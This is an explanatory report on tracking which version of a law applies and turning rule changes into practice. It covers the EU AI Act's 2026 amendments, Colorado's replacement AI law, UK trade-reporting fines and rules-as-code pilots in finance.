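This arrangement goes back to 1874, when Congress enacted a restatement of all federal law and repealed the originals. The restatement turned out to have numerous errors. In the 1920s the House tried the same thing, but the Senate objected to repealing the older laws. They compromised on the Code of 1926, which was only evidence of the law. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee responsible, asked readers to report mistakes: "Scrutinize it. Test it. It is only presumed to be the law."

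### The insurance rule that disappeared from the US Code

In 1916 Congress allowed national banks in places with no more than 5,000 inhabitants to sell insurance. Early editions of the United States Code included the rule as section 92 of Title 12. The editors of the 1952 edition dropped it, with a note that Congress had repealed it in 1918, and later editions also left it out. But Congress and the banking regulators kept treating it as law, and Congress amended it in 1982.

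In 1986 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, relied on section 92 to let the United States National Bank of Oregon sell insurance to customers nationwide through its branch in Banks, Oregon, a town of 489 people. Associations of insurance agents sued, arguing that the section allowed sales only to people in the town. They did not argue that Congress had repealed it, and their lawyer declined to do so even when the appeals court raised the point. The court ordered further written arguments and ruled that the section was no longer law.

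In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had never repealed the provision at issue. The dispute was about the placement of quotation marks, as the opinion on FindLaw explains.

The 1916 Act amended earlier law through a series of instructions, each followed by new wording in quotation marks. One instruction amended section 5202 of the Revised Statutes, which limited how much debt a bank could take on. The quotation marks for that instruction closed several paragraphs later, after the insurance rule, which made the rule look like part of section 5202. In 1918 Congress rewrote section 5202 and kept only the debt limit. On a literal reading, that also removed the insurance rule.

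Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, agreed that anyone who followed the punctuation would reach this result. But he concluded that the marks were in the wrong place, and that Congress had put the insurance rule in section 13 of the Federal Reserve Act, which the 1918 law did not touch. He relied on other evidence in the statutes:

- The 1916 Act began with a statement that Congress was amending the Federal Reserve Act. Its title mentioned no other law, although titles at the time typically named each law that Congress was changing.
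- The instruction about section 5202 was a copy. Congress had used the same sentence in section 13 of the original Federal Reserve Act in 1913. In 1916 it restated the whole of section 13, changed some parts and repeated the rest, including this sentence.
- Inside the same quotation marks, just before the insurance rule, was a paragraph about the powers of Federal Reserve banks. It referred to "this Act", which had to mean the Federal Reserve Act.

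The Code's editors made an understandable mistake, since the appeals court read the punctuation the same way forty years later. Checking the 1916 Act in the Statutes at Large would not have been enough to correct it, because the misplaced marks were there too. The Court had to compare the 1916 Act with the 1913 law it amended.

The editors' mistake did not change the law, because Title 12 was only a compilation. If Congress had enacted the title without section 92 and repealed the underlying statutes, the rule would no longer have been law. Anyone who noticed that Congress was amending a section the Code listed as repealed had good reason to check the original Acts.

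### Identifying a version

The EU and many European countries use the European Legislation Identifier (ELI), a scheme for web addresses that always lead to the same legal text. On EUR-Lex, the AI Act's identifier contains "reg" for regulation, the year 2024, the number 1689 and "oj" for the Official Journal. The "oj" ending means that the link leads to the Act as first published, without the 2026 changes. If a company uses this link in its compliance documents, it directs staff to a text that has been partly out of date since 27 July 2026. The link to a consolidated text includes that version's start date.

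Software often needs a single paragraph and its history rather than a whole document. Akoma Ntoso is an open XML format for this purpose. It came out of a United Nations project for African parliaments and became an international standard in 2018. The format distinguishes the law itself (the "work"), each dated wording of it (an "expression") and each file that contains that wording (a "manifestation"). Every article and paragraph has its own identifier. An editor can store the old and new wording of Article 111(2) in one file, with start and end dates for each. A program can then assemble the text that applied on any given day.

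Editors can also record when a provision is in force separately from when it applies, which would suit the "nudification" ban. But the format depends on the dates people enter, and it would not have helped the editors of the 1952 Code.

To reproduce an answer later, you need a precise address for the text and two dates: the day whose law is in question (the governed day) and the day someone looked it up (the consultation day). Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. One reason to keep both is that corrections can be backdated. Another is that editors take time to add amendments. If a UK amendment takes effect on 1 May and the editors add it in July, looking up the law for 15 May will give one text in June and another in August.

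The editors of legislation.gov.uk publish both dates. On the page for the Interpretation Act 1978 as at 9 May 2005, they also state that the Act was up to date with all changes known to be in force by 6 March 2025. The machine-readable version for 4 July 2018 includes the date 22 May 2024, apparently when they last modified the file.

On EUR-Lex, the start date covers only the day whose rules are being checked, so readers have to note the day they consulted the site themselves. A sensible record would include the web address, the article and paragraph, both dates and a saved copy of the text, since the website may show something different later.

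### A worked example

Suppose a company plans to start selling software on 1 March 2027 that screens job applicants, a high-risk use under Annex III of the AI Act. On 1 June 2026, and again on 1 August 2026, the company asks its lawyer whether the high-risk duties will bind the system. The governed period starts on 1 March 2027 both times, and only the consultation day differs.

Which text applied on a given day depends on two provisions. Article 113 sets the dates from which the duties apply. Under Article 111(2), systems that were on the market before a cut-off date have to comply only if their design changes significantly from that date on.

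| | 1 June 2026 | 1 August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in force | The 2024 Act | The 2024 Act with the 2026 amendments |
| Start of the duties for Annex III uses (Article 113) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cut-off for the grace period (Article 111(2)) | 2 August 2026 | The date in Article 113, probably 2 December 2027 |
| Is a first sale on 1 March 2027 before the cut-off? | No | Yes |
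| Do the high-risk duties bind the system? | Yes, from the first sale | Only once its design changes significantly, on or after 2 December 2027 |

Both answers were right on the day the lawyer gave them. Without the consultation date, the June advice would look like a mistake to anyone reading the files a year later. A careful lawyer would also have told the company in June that an amendment was pending, since Parliament voted on it 15 days later.

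The two dates also help with 24 to 26 July, when lawmakers had published the amendment but it was not yet in force. The old text was still the law on those days, but anyone asking about March 2027 could already read the text that would apply by then.

The August answer depends on an interpretation. In the old Article 111(2), lawmakers named 2 August 2026 as the cut-off. In the new one they named no date and referred instead to "the date of application of Chapter III referred to in Article 113". But Article 113 gives several dates for Chapter III:

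| Part of Chapter III | Date of application |
| --- | --- |
| Section 4, on the national authorities that approve assessment bodies, and on those bodies | 2 August 2025 |
| Section 5, on standards, conformity assessment and registration, and Article 6(5), on Commission guidelines | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |
| Sections 1 to 3, for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sections 1 to 3, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

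If the cut-off were in August 2025 or August 2026, a system first sold in March 2027 would miss the grace period and have to comply from 2 December 2027.

The December 2027 cut-off is the better reading for this system. Lawmakers deleted the old date of 2 August 2026, which would have been pointless if they still meant that date. Recital 39 of the EU's 2026 regulation also describes the rule as covering systems on the market before "the relevant provisions" apply. For a company selling a high-risk system, those are mainly Sections 1 to 3, which contain the duties. The recital does not remove all doubt, because it also mentions "the date specified in Article 111(2)", where there is no date. A company that relies on the grace period should record this reading as an assumption and check it against any later guidance or judgment.

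The company would also have to consider the following:

- The date of the first sale decides the matter. According to recital 39, later units of the same type and model share the grace period, so the company should keep proof of when it first lawfully sold the system in the EU.
- The company must judge whether each update is a significant design change. This will be difficult for software with frequent updates. In one sentence of the recital lawmakers required an "unchanged" design, and in another they referred to a "significant change". The binding article has only the "significant" test.
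- If the system is intended for public authorities, such as a city government that hires staff, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes.

### Checking summaries against the source

Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) resembles a consolidated text, but it does not show the law that Parliament and the Council adopted. The law firm merged the Commission's November 2025 proposal into the AI Act, with additions in green and deletions in red. It clearly labelled the pages as a proposal, and the document was useful while Parliament and the Council were negotiating. However, it contains the 2024 definition of "safety component" because the Commission had not proposed to change it. A manufacturer who used the document in August 2026 would have missed the narrower definition in the adopted law.

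The note from European Parliament Research gives the wrong adoption date, 29 May. This error is less harmful because no duty depends on the date, which is also easy to check. A footnote in the regulation gives the June dates of both votes, and the presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the text on 8 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a version of the text from 18 June, still has a blank where the date belongs. The researchers had not corrected the error when they updated the note on 21 October.

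In the same note's timeline, most of the Act's rules "come into force" on 2 August 2026, but that is the date they start to apply. The note's application dates for Chapter III do match the regulation, so a reader could use it to find the right provision and then take the wording from the Official Journal.

The Tech Times article counted down to Colorado's old deadline of 30 June only in its headline and subheading. In the first paragraph, the reporter called that deadline "effectively dead" and gave 1 January 2027 as the new date. Many people would have seen only the headline or the summary in the page's metadata, which repeated the countdown. Search engines and social networks often display that summary.

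Further down the article, the reporter made a smaller error, writing that the replacement bill cleared the House on 9 May, "three weeks" before 30 June. The gap was more than seven weeks. The article links to the legislature's page for SB 26-189, where readers can check the dates.

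## How does an organisation turn a changed rule into changed practice?

Once a company knows which text applies, it still has to change what its staff and software do. Banks call this work regulatory change management, which means finding rule changes, deciding which ones concern the bank, and altering policies, systems and contracts to match. Banks do this under close supervision, so most of the evidence on how it goes wrong comes from finance.

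### How much there is to follow

Organisations usually have a formal process because of the volume of new material. *Cost of Compliance 2022* (Hammond and Cowan, 2022) reports that the monitoring service Thomson Reuters sells to financial firms recorded 64,152 regulatory alerts across 190 countries in 2021. It gives the average as 246 a day, which matches the total only if it means working days. Subscribers get an alert when a regulator publishes something, so many alerts probably change nobody's duties.

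Thomson Reuters counted 8,704 alerts in 2008 and 57,364 in 2018, but it also went from monitoring 50 organisations to monitoring 982, so alerts per organisation fell by about two thirds. Much of the apparent growth may come from the company watching more regulators. The fall in alerts per organisation does not show that rule-making slowed down, because the regulators added later were probably smaller and published less.

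Regulators report far lower numbers because they count projects. Twice a year, nine UK authorities, including the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publish a joint calendar of projects they expect to take up substantial time at financial firms. The May edition, the Financial Services Regulatory Initiatives Forum's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), lists 135 projects for the next two years. The previous edition had 124, according to the FCA's *Regulators Forum publishes Regulatory Initiatives Grid to support innovation and stability*. The authorities do not update an edition after publishing it, and Investment Week's *FCA reveals regulatory priorities for investment management* (2026) reported a new one on 17 November, so a firm still planning from the May grid is using an outdated calendar.

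Some planned rules are never adopted. During the last legislature, EU lawmakers gave the Commission about 430 powers to write detailed financial rules, according to the European Commission's *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025). In October 2025 the Commission announced that it would not adopt the "non-essential" ones before October 2027. The law firm note CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2* puts the number of these at 115, more than a quarter of the total. Some have legal deadlines, which the Commission wants to amend or repeal. A bank that had scheduled work around those deadlines would have to reschedule it.

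AI accounts for a small but growing part of this. CUBE, a company that sells regulatory monitoring software, published 157 items on AI rules in finance between June 2024 and May 2025, almost twice as many as in the previous year, according to FF News.

### Deciding whether a change applies

*Simplifying Compliance* (MacNeil, Cummins and colleagues) describes compliance as three steps: looking for every legal duty that the firm's activities trigger, working out what type of rule each one is, and then adjusting behaviour.

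An organisation should base its search for rule changes on official sources, such as official journals, regulators' publication pages and court judgments, and use newsletters and law-firm notes as early warnings.

An organisation can break a rule by relying on an incomplete official list. Between June 2013 and July 2015, Goldman Sachs International, the bank's London arm, failed to report about 8.8 million share trades to the FCA. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2019), the bank had used a list of reportable instruments that the EU's markets regulator maintained, and the list omitted the shares in question, which traded on the BATS Chi-X exchange. The bank still had to report the trades because the duty came from the rule, not the list.

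Courts can also change a firm's duties without changing the text of a rule. In October 2024 the Court of Appeal in England held that car dealers who arranged loans could owe their customers a duty of loyalty, and so had to fully disclose the commission lenders paid them. MacNeil and colleagues cite an estimate of £23 billion for UK banks' potential liability. The Supreme Court rejected that duty in August 2025, but lenders had to plan around it for the nine months in between.

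Once a firm has found a rule change, someone has to decide whether it applies to the firm. That person needs to know whether lawmakers have adopted the text or only proposed it, when it applies, and whether the firm and its systems fall within its definitions. The type of rule matters too. A firm may depart from guidance or a voluntary code, for example, but it should write down why.

An organisation also needs to record why it decided that a rule does not apply. For example, a lender whose trained employees properly review every credit score before deciding falls outside California's rules on automated decisions only because of that review. If the lender later halves the review team and employees start approving scores unread, the rules will probably apply, even though they have not changed. Compliance staff will notice only if they recorded the reason for their original decision and asked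 the lending department to tell them when the review process changes.

### A sample register entry

The organisation records each legal duty that applies to it in an obligation register, which links the duty to its source text, an owner and the controls (checks or procedures, such as a second signature) that meet it. The example below is for an invented lender that uses scoring software on loan applications in Colorado. According to the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's note *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the state's new AI law requires deployers such as this lender to keep, for three years, the records reasonably required to show their compliance.

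| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Duty | Keep for three years the records reasonably required to show compliance |
| Source and version | Colorado SB 26-189, enacted text of May 2026, record-keeping provision for deployers. Consulted 1 December 2026, copy saved |
| Status | Law; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Why it applies | The software's score affects whether Colorado residents get a loan |
| The lender's reading | The records include the notice, the score, the explanation sent, and any correction or human review. The lender counts three years from the last event in a case, as a cautious assumption |
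| Systems and contracts | Scoring software, customer letters, supplier contract |
| Owner and internal deadline | Head of loan operations, 15 December 2026 |
| Control | The loan system saves the records for each case and blocks early deletion |
| Test | Each quarter, someone outside loan operations picks 25 refused applications and tries to retrieve the full record for each |
| Evidence | Test results, the approved software change, sign-off on this entry |
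| Review triggers | The attorney general's final rules, due by 1 January 2027; a court order in a lawsuit over the law; an amending bill; a new version of the scoring software |

The source row shows the date the lender consulted the text, and the status row shows the date the duty starts, so anyone can later work out what the lender knew.

The lender's interpretation gets its own row because the Act's wording does not settle every question. After Goldman Sachs's reporting errors, an outside reviewer whom the FCA had required the bank to appoint recommended that it keep more detailed records of how it interpreted the reporting rules. The regulator's guidance on those rules went through four versions between 2007 and 2015. If a bank had recorded its interpretation without noting which version of the guidance it relied on, staff could not have told later whether the interpretation was still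 current.

Contracts are easy to overlook when a rule changes. Colorado's law voids any contract clause that makes one party cover another's liability for breaking that law. It also limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, advertised or agreed to by contract. The lender should therefore check that its supplier contract names credit decisions as a use, and should not rely on an indemnity it negotiated under the old law.

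CUBE surveyed more than 2,000 senior compliance and risk officers and found that 74% of institutions took over a year to go from identifying a change to implementing it fully, according to FinTech Global's *The CUBE Read notes 3 shifts in financial services regulation*. Family Wealth Report's *Compliance Corner* (2025) reports that in the same survey, 98% of respondents had at least some automation in the process, yet 21% called the process ineffective. CUBE sells software for this problem and has an interest in showing that it is serious, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Colorado left only seven and a half months between its replacement law and the start date, and in the EU, the high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act are now less than a year away. A company as slow as the majority in the survey would miss both dates unless it had already started.

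### What supervisors expect

Change management is one of twelve factors that US bank examiners consider when they rate how well an institution complies with consumer protection law, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. They have used this system, the FFIEC's *Uniform Interagency Consumer Compliance Rating System* (2016), since 31 March 2017. The FFIEC is the council through which the US financial regulators coordinate. The table paraphrases what examiners look for.

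| Rating | How management handles changes in law, markets and products |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Anticipates changes, responds promptly in every affected business line, and checks afterwards that its actions worked |
| 2 | Responds adequately and in time, and evaluates product changes before and after making them |
| 3 | Responds inadequately or too late |
| 4 | Responds in a seriously deficient way |
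| 5 | Fails to monitor changes or respond to them |

The top two ratings differ mainly in foresight and follow-up. To earn a 1, for example, a bank must update its training before a new law takes effect, while a bank can earn a 2 by keeping its training in line with changes.

Examiners can give a bank a poor rating even if they find no violations, because weak procedures could lead to violations later. They can also give a good rating (1 or 2) to a bank that has broken the law, if the effect on consumers was limited and the bank found and fixed the problem itself. This gives banks a reason to look for their own mistakes. Under the 1980 system that this one replaced, examiners focused more on testing transactions for errors.

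The FFIEC expects more formal systems from larger and riskier institutions. Its expectations also apply to outside suppliers, and a bank that outsources work remains responsible for compliance. This matters for AI because many firms buy it from suppliers.

The ratings are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how often poor change management lowers a bank's rating. Examiners also use no fixed weights. One commenter on the draft called the distinctions between levels subjective, and the agencies replied that their descriptions were clear enough.

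Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written strategy for regulatory compliance, including procedures for managing modifications to the system. These procedures focus on changes to the product, so a provider would have to add its own procedure for changes to the law.

### Two fines for faulty reports

Banks in the UK must send the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a report on each reportable trade, which the FCA uses to look for insider dealing and market manipulation. On 5 November 2007 new EU rules changed which trades banks had to report and standardised the information in each report. In 2019 the FCA fined two banks for reporting errors that went back to that month.

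| | Goldman Sachs International | UBS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period of errors | November 2007 to March 2017 | November 2007 to May 2017 |
| Reports affected | 220.2 million | 135.8 million |
| Of these, trades that needed no report | 6.6 million | 49.1 million |
| Fine | £34,344,700 | £27,599,400 |
| Fine before 30% settlement discount | £49,063,900 | £39,427,795 |

At both UBS and Goldman Sachs, the FCA blamed weaknesses in change management, the upkeep of reference data (such as the codes that identify trading partners), and testing. The details below come from the Goldman Sachs notice.

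The bank prepared for the new rules for two years before they took effect, but its reporting problems came partly from changes it made later. Until April 2010, the team responsible for the reports did not always hear about new business or changes to the traders' software. On a few occasions, technical staff changed that software without the team knowing, so the team could not adjust the reporting system to match.

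The bank responded by requiring its reporting team to sign off every new activity and every significant change, whether or not anyone expected it to affect the reports. This is a good rule for AI systems too, because a developer who updates a hiring tool may not know that the update could end a grace period under the AI Act.

But a sign-off on new changes does not catch existing mistakes. Since November 2007 the bank's software had been combining some separate trades made in the same second at the same price into one report. The technical staff do not appear to have asked the reporting or compliance teams whether the rules allowed this. In early 2016 the bank found the error, which had affected about 17.2 million reports.

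In 2009 the bank's internal auditors found that its checks focused on whether reports were accurate and paid less attention to whether any were missing. Later the bank rebuilt its list of trades independently, compared it with what the regulator had received, and found errors that its new, more detailed controls had missed. The test in the sample register entry likewise starts from refused applications, because a test that started from the saved records would never find a missing record.

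The FCA did not say how much of the fine was due to change management. The change-management failings ended in April 2010, but the testing weaknesses lasted until March 2015. In the largest single error, which affected 72.7 million reports, the bank identified three clearing houses by their owners' codes instead of their own. Poor change management was probably a contributing cause but not the main one.

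These firms were not reckless. Goldman Sachs found most of the errors itself, and no customers lost money. The FCA had already fined twelve other firms over the same reporting rules, which suggests that many banks found the rules hard to put into practice. Goldman Sachs began its main repair programme in 2009 but did not finish installing the controls until 2015, partly because few people understood both the rules and the systems.

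### Preparing when the rule may change

The banks at least knew that the 2007 rules would take effect. A company preparing for an AI rule also has to consider that lawmakers may replace the rule before it takes effect. A small calculation with invented costs shows what the decision to prepare depends on.

Suppose that preparing now costs 100. If the company waits and the rule stands, it has to rush and pays 180. If it waits and lawmakers replace the rule with a lighter one, complying with the replacement costs 60. A company that prepared early also has to comply with the replacement, but it can reuse some of its work. Let r be the share of the 60 that the early work already covers, and p the chance of replacement. The expected costs are:

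- Preparing now: 100 + 60p(1 − r)
- Waiting: 180(1 − p) + 60p, which equals 180 − 120p

Preparing is cheaper when p is below 80/(180 − 60r).

| Share of early work that carries over (r) | Preparing is cheaper if the chance of replacement is below | Expected cost of preparing if that chance is 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 44% | 130 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 115 |
| 1 | 67% | 100 |

With a 50% chance of replacement, waiting costs 120 on average. Waiting is therefore cheaper if nothing carries over, and preparing is cheaper if half does.

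A company can decide separately when to do each piece of compliance work. Almost any AI rule requires a company to know which AI systems it uses, what they do and who supplies them, so an inventory is likely to stay useful when the rules change, and it costs little to make. A form that follows one law's template, or a registration in one authority's database, is less likely to stay useful. Firms therefore tend to begin with duties that many regimes share.

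The thresholds depend heavily on the cost of rushing. If rushing costs 140 instead of 180, preparing is worthwhile only when the chance of replacement is below 29% with no carry-over, or below 50% with full carry-over. Nobody knows the exact chance of replacement, but a company only has to judge whether it is above or below the threshold.

The calculation also treats the choice as final, but a real company can wait a few months and reconsider. The latest safe starting date is the deadline minus the time the work takes. A provider that needs nine months to prepare for the Annex III duties, which apply from 2 December 2027, has to start by 2 March 2027. Before then, it can do the reusable work and follow developments such as the progress of technical standards.

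When a rule is postponed rather than replaced, the work done to prepare for it is still useful. But a company that prepared for August 2026 paid for that work sooner than it needed to, and it may have to redo parts once the Commission publishes its guidance. The model also leaves out fines and the harm to people whose applications an unchecked system wrongly rejects.

### Would this advice have worked in Colorado?

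The replacement law does not require an inventory, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon still recommend one because companies need it to send the right notices and answer requests. They also advise checking every entry against the new law's exclusions for advertising and clerical uses.

Firms could reuse more of an inventory if it recorded facts about each system, because facts stay useful longer than legal labels. An entry that said only "high-risk: yes" recorded a category the law no longer uses. An entry that said "scores loan applicants from 1 to 100, and a loan officer sees the score before deciding" helps a lawyer apply the Colorado, California or EU rules.

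Impact assessments are a harder case because they also looked like a shared duty. EU data protection law requires one before high-risk processing of personal data, and the AI Act requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. A firm that followed the advice to start with common duties could reasonably have started with these assessments, but Colorado then dropped its requirement. A lender with European customers could probably reuse some of that work, but for a lender that operated only in Colorado, it no longer had a purpose under the state's AI law. A company should therefore start with duties shared by several of the regimes that bind it.

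Firms also had some warning. The governor set up a working group in October 2025, and in mid-March 2026 the group released a proposal that the legislature later adopted almost word for word. A firm that reconsidered its estimate in March could have paused its impact assessments and continued with its inventory and notices. Pausing them would still have been a risk, since earlier bills had failed and the old law was due to apply on 30 June.

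Companies that started early lost much less in the EU than in Colorado, because most of the EU's high-risk duties survived the July 2026 amendment in substance. Colorado's new law may not last either. Shook, Hardy & Bacon warned in May that the existing lawsuit might expand to cover it and that the US Justice Department might bring its own.

### What small organisations can reasonably do

A small organisation cannot follow hundreds of alerts a day and does not need to. For example, a recruitment agency in Denver with 40 staff and one tool that ranks job applicants needs to follow the attorney general's rule-making, the Colorado legislature's bills and news from its supplier. One person, with a deputy, could check these once a month and on a few fixed dates, such as the first working day of January 2027, when the final rules should be out.

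Under the new law, developers can make the disclosures they owe to deployers through public release notes, so the agency may never get an email about an important change. Whoever looks after the tool should subscribe to its release notes, and the contract should require direct notice if the supplier changes how the tool ranks people.

The register can be a spreadsheet with one row for each main duty: notices, explanations, corrections, human review and records. The agency can leave out some of the columns a bank would use, but it should keep the source, the date someone checked it, the owner and the review trigger. Every few months, the agency can pick three rejected applicants and check whether staff can find the notice and explain the result.

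Outside help is often free. In the UK, the grid refers firms to the FCA's monthly newsletter and to a page where the data protection regulator lists the guidance it is writing and when it expects to publish it. Trade associations often summarise changes for their members. A small firm can also share a lawyer with similar businesses, since most of the legal reading will be the same for all of them. Each firm still has to decide whether its own use of a tool falls under the rule, because the lawyer will not know how its staff use the tool, for example that a recruiter has stopped reading the applications it ranks last.

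## What did finance learn from writing rules as code?

Small firms can share the cost of a lawyer, but each one still has to build the lawyer's interpretation of a rule into its own procedures and software. Financial regulators and banks have tried to share that work too. A regulator or an industry body writes the rule once as code, and every firm runs that code on its own data. When the rule changes, firms install a new version.

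A rule written as code is machine-executable, meaning a computer can run it on data and produce an answer, such as whether a lender has broken a limit. A machine-readable rule is ordinary text with labels that software can search and sort. Most of the trials in finance dealt with rules for reporting to regulators, because those rules mostly specify which data firms must send and in what form.

### One rule, before and after an amendment

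In 2018 the FCA and the Bank of England tested the idea on a limit on large mortgages. As they described the rule then, no more than 15% of the mortgages a lender sold could exceed 4.5 times the borrower's declared income. Lenders reported their sales every quarter. As simple logic, the rule looks like this:

```
large  = loan > 4.5 × income
share  = large mortgages sold in the quarter ÷ all mortgages sold in the quarter
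breach = share > 15%
```

A lender that sold 1,000 mortgages in a quarter, 180 of them large, has a share of 18% and is in breach.

Now suppose (this amendment is invented) that the regulator raises the limit to 20% from 1 July 2027. Only the last line changes:

```
limit  = 15% for quarters that end before 1 July 2027, otherwise 20%
breach = share > limit
```

With the same 18%, the lender breaches the limit in the second quarter of 2027 but not in the third. The programmer keeps the old limit and its dates, so anyone can rerun an earlier quarter under the rule that applied then.

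Changing a definition is harder. A couple who borrow £200,000 and earn £40,000 in salaries and £10,000 in bonuses have a loan of four times their income if bonuses count and five times if they do not. The term "declared income" does not specify whether bonuses count, so whoever writes the code has to decide. If the regulator later excludes bonuses, the new code will need salary and bonus as separate figures. A lender that stored only the total would have to go back to its files, however quickly the update arrived.

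### The UK pilots

The FCA receives about 500,000 scheduled reports a year, according to its project overview, *Digital regulatory reporting*. From June to December 2018, the FCA and the Bank of England worked with Barclays, Credit Suisse, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander on a prototype for producing such reports automatically.

The team coded two rules, the mortgage limit and the minimum core capital a bank must hold. Engineers and experts on the rules wrote the code together in JavaScript. The regulator's part of the system sent the code to the firms' parts, which ran it on made-up data and returned only the result.

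The prototype worked, but the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Pilot Phase 1 Report* lists several problems. Many instructions were not detailed enough to translate directly into code, even where the drafters had meant them to be unambiguous, so a person had to add assumptions. The team considered ways to make translation easier, such as writing rules in a simplified, highly structured language, but none had been shown to work on a large scale. It was also unclear who would be liable if a central body made a mistake in the code.

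In the second phase, from February to October 2019, HSBC joined and the team began studying costs. The FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* estimates that a large lender spent £450,000 a year on staff for routine mortgage reporting and another £700,000 on responding to changes. About 15% of the total was spent on interpreting rules and roughly two thirds on preparing data and producing the reports, so most of the cost would remain if code only made a rule's meaning clear.

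The team therefore assumed that a new central body would also produce the reports. It would cost £5.31 million to set up and £3.03 million a year to run. Once a large lender had paid its share, it would save only about 2% a year on mortgage reporting. The team then changed the assumptions to see when the lender would recover its investment:

| Scenario for a large lender | Investment recovered |
| --- | --- |
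| Mortgage reports only | Not within ten years |
| The same, but reusing existing standards | Year 3 |
| Mortgage reports, with a £3 million rule change soon after the launch | Year 4 |
| Mortgage reports and two other kinds of report | Year 7 |

The project team estimated these figures, and no bank had used the system for live reports. Still, the third row is relevant to AI governance. Shared code was a poor investment for a stable set of mortgage reports but a reasonable one once the rules changed, because each firm would otherwise have paid for the same change.

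The team also spent six weeks on a common set of definitions for ten mortgage reports. It reduced 860 definitions to 160, though nobody had yet validated the result. This work would be useful even without executable rules. An outside review reached a similar view. According to the FCA's *PA Consulting Digital Regulatory Reporting review phase 1 and 2*, the consultants advised the regulators to write a data dictionary with precise definitions of the rulebook's terms before choosing a coding method.

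The regulators largely took that advice and moved on to data standards. The Bank of England's current project, launched in spring 2025, has more modest aims, according to its *How are we improving data collection?*. These include building an online portal and deleting reporting templates that are duplicates or that staff rarely use. Deleting a report removes the whole cost of producing it, which code cannot do.

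### Derivatives reporting

Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else such as an interest rate, were a more promising subject. The four firms that gave the UK team figures spent an average of about £7.1 million a year on derivatives reporting, around six times the cost of mortgage reporting, and reported to an average of seven jurisdictions. The industry also had data standards to build on.

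The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, released its own shared code in November 2022, just before new US reporting rules took effect. It works as follows:

1. A committee of firms agrees on how to read each reporting rule.
2. ISDA has that reading written as code, using the Common Domain Model, an open-source standard for describing trades.
3. A firm converts its trade data into the standard and runs the code, which produces a finished report.
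4. The firm sends the report to a trade repository, a company that collects trade records for regulators.
5. When a regulator amends the rule, the committee revises its reading and ISDA updates the code.

The code is free. It covers rewritten rules in the US, the EU, the UK, Japan, Australia, Singapore, Canada and Hong Kong, according to the *DRR InfoHub* (2023), which ISDA still updates. ISDA has promised to cover 14 sets of rules in nine jurisdictions.

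#### Adoption and costs

In November 2025, three years after the code's release, four organisations were using it: JP Morgan, BNP Paribas, Banque Pictet and the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation. Another 15 were testing it, according to a study by ISDA (2025) and the consultancy Capgemini, which interviewed adopters. ISDA has more than 1,000 members, although not all of them have to report derivatives.

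In March 2026, ISDA announced that the London Stock Exchange Group had built the code into TradeAgent, its platform for processing trades (ISDA, 2026). The French investment bank Natixis CIB adopted the code in April (ISDA, 2026). The TradeAgent integration may matter more, because firms that use such a platform can benefit without installing the code themselves.

The interviewed firms needed 12 to 21 months for their first implementation, but less than three months for each additional jurisdiction. One reused 92% of its existing code for Canada's new rules. Some reported savings of up to 50%. All of them paid for the work from existing budgets for the rewritten rules, which fits the UK team's finding that shared code makes most sense when a rule is changing anyway.

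The savings are probably higher than an average firm could expect, because ISDA wants more firms to adopt its code and the study covers only those that chose to. *JP Morgan retools Isda's CDM for an AI world* (Jheeta, 2026) reports another obstacle, which is that the Common Domain Model relies on a niche programming language. It also reports that JP Morgan has made contributions that could help to raise adoption.

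The shared code covered what to report, but adopters also still had to write their own logic for deciding which trades to report and to whom. In autumn 2026 ISDA invited bids to build a tool for these decisions, according to the news list on ISDA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR)*.

#### Errors

When the EU's rewritten rules started in April 2024, trade repositories initially rejected nearly 25% of reports because of data errors, according to WatersTechnology's *Regis-TR and the Emir Refit blame game*. One bank in ISDA's study had 98.2% of its reports accepted under the same rules, and another had 100% accepted under Singapore's rules when they took effect.

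The gap is large, but it reflects more than the effect of the code. The 25% covers the whole market, including firms far smaller than the adopters, and some of the problems came from the repositories. The adopters' figures come from two banks that ISDA interviewed.

A repository can also accept a report that is wrong, because it can check whether a field contains a valid code but not always whether the code is the right one. For example, the wrong clearing-house codes in Goldman Sachs's reports were real codes. An acceptance rate leaves out reports that a firm never sent. ISDA's study gives no figure for either kind of error.

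Some firms use ISDA's code only to check their own reporting systems. They run the two side by side and investigate any difference. This is easier to reverse than replacing their systems entirely, and it can reveal a misreading of the rules in either the firm's system or ISDA's code.

*Report once* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in August that the EU's markets regulator plans to change the rules again by merging three reporting regimes, and that critics expect little benefit. ISDA has coded the EU's derivatives rules and is now coding its rules on securities trades and securities financing. If the merger goes ahead, ISDA may have to rewrite parts of that code soon after finishing it, though it would do this once, rather than every firm doing it separately.

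### Tagging the text instead

FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers in the United States, chose a lighter approach in 2022. It drew up a standard list of terms and used them to tag about 40 of its most-viewed rules. People can search the tagged rules online, and firms' software can retrieve them directly.

The Akoma Ntoso format marks the structure of a law, while FINRA's tags describe what a passage is about. If FINRA amended a rule tagged with, say, "customer account", a firm's software could find every internal procedure with the same tag and send them to the person responsible. That person would still read the amendment and decide what to do.

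Tagging needs much less agreement than coding because nobody has to settle what a rule requires in every case. It also saves less work, and it still takes some judgement, since a rule with a missing tag will not appear in a search for that term.

### Whose reading is in the code?

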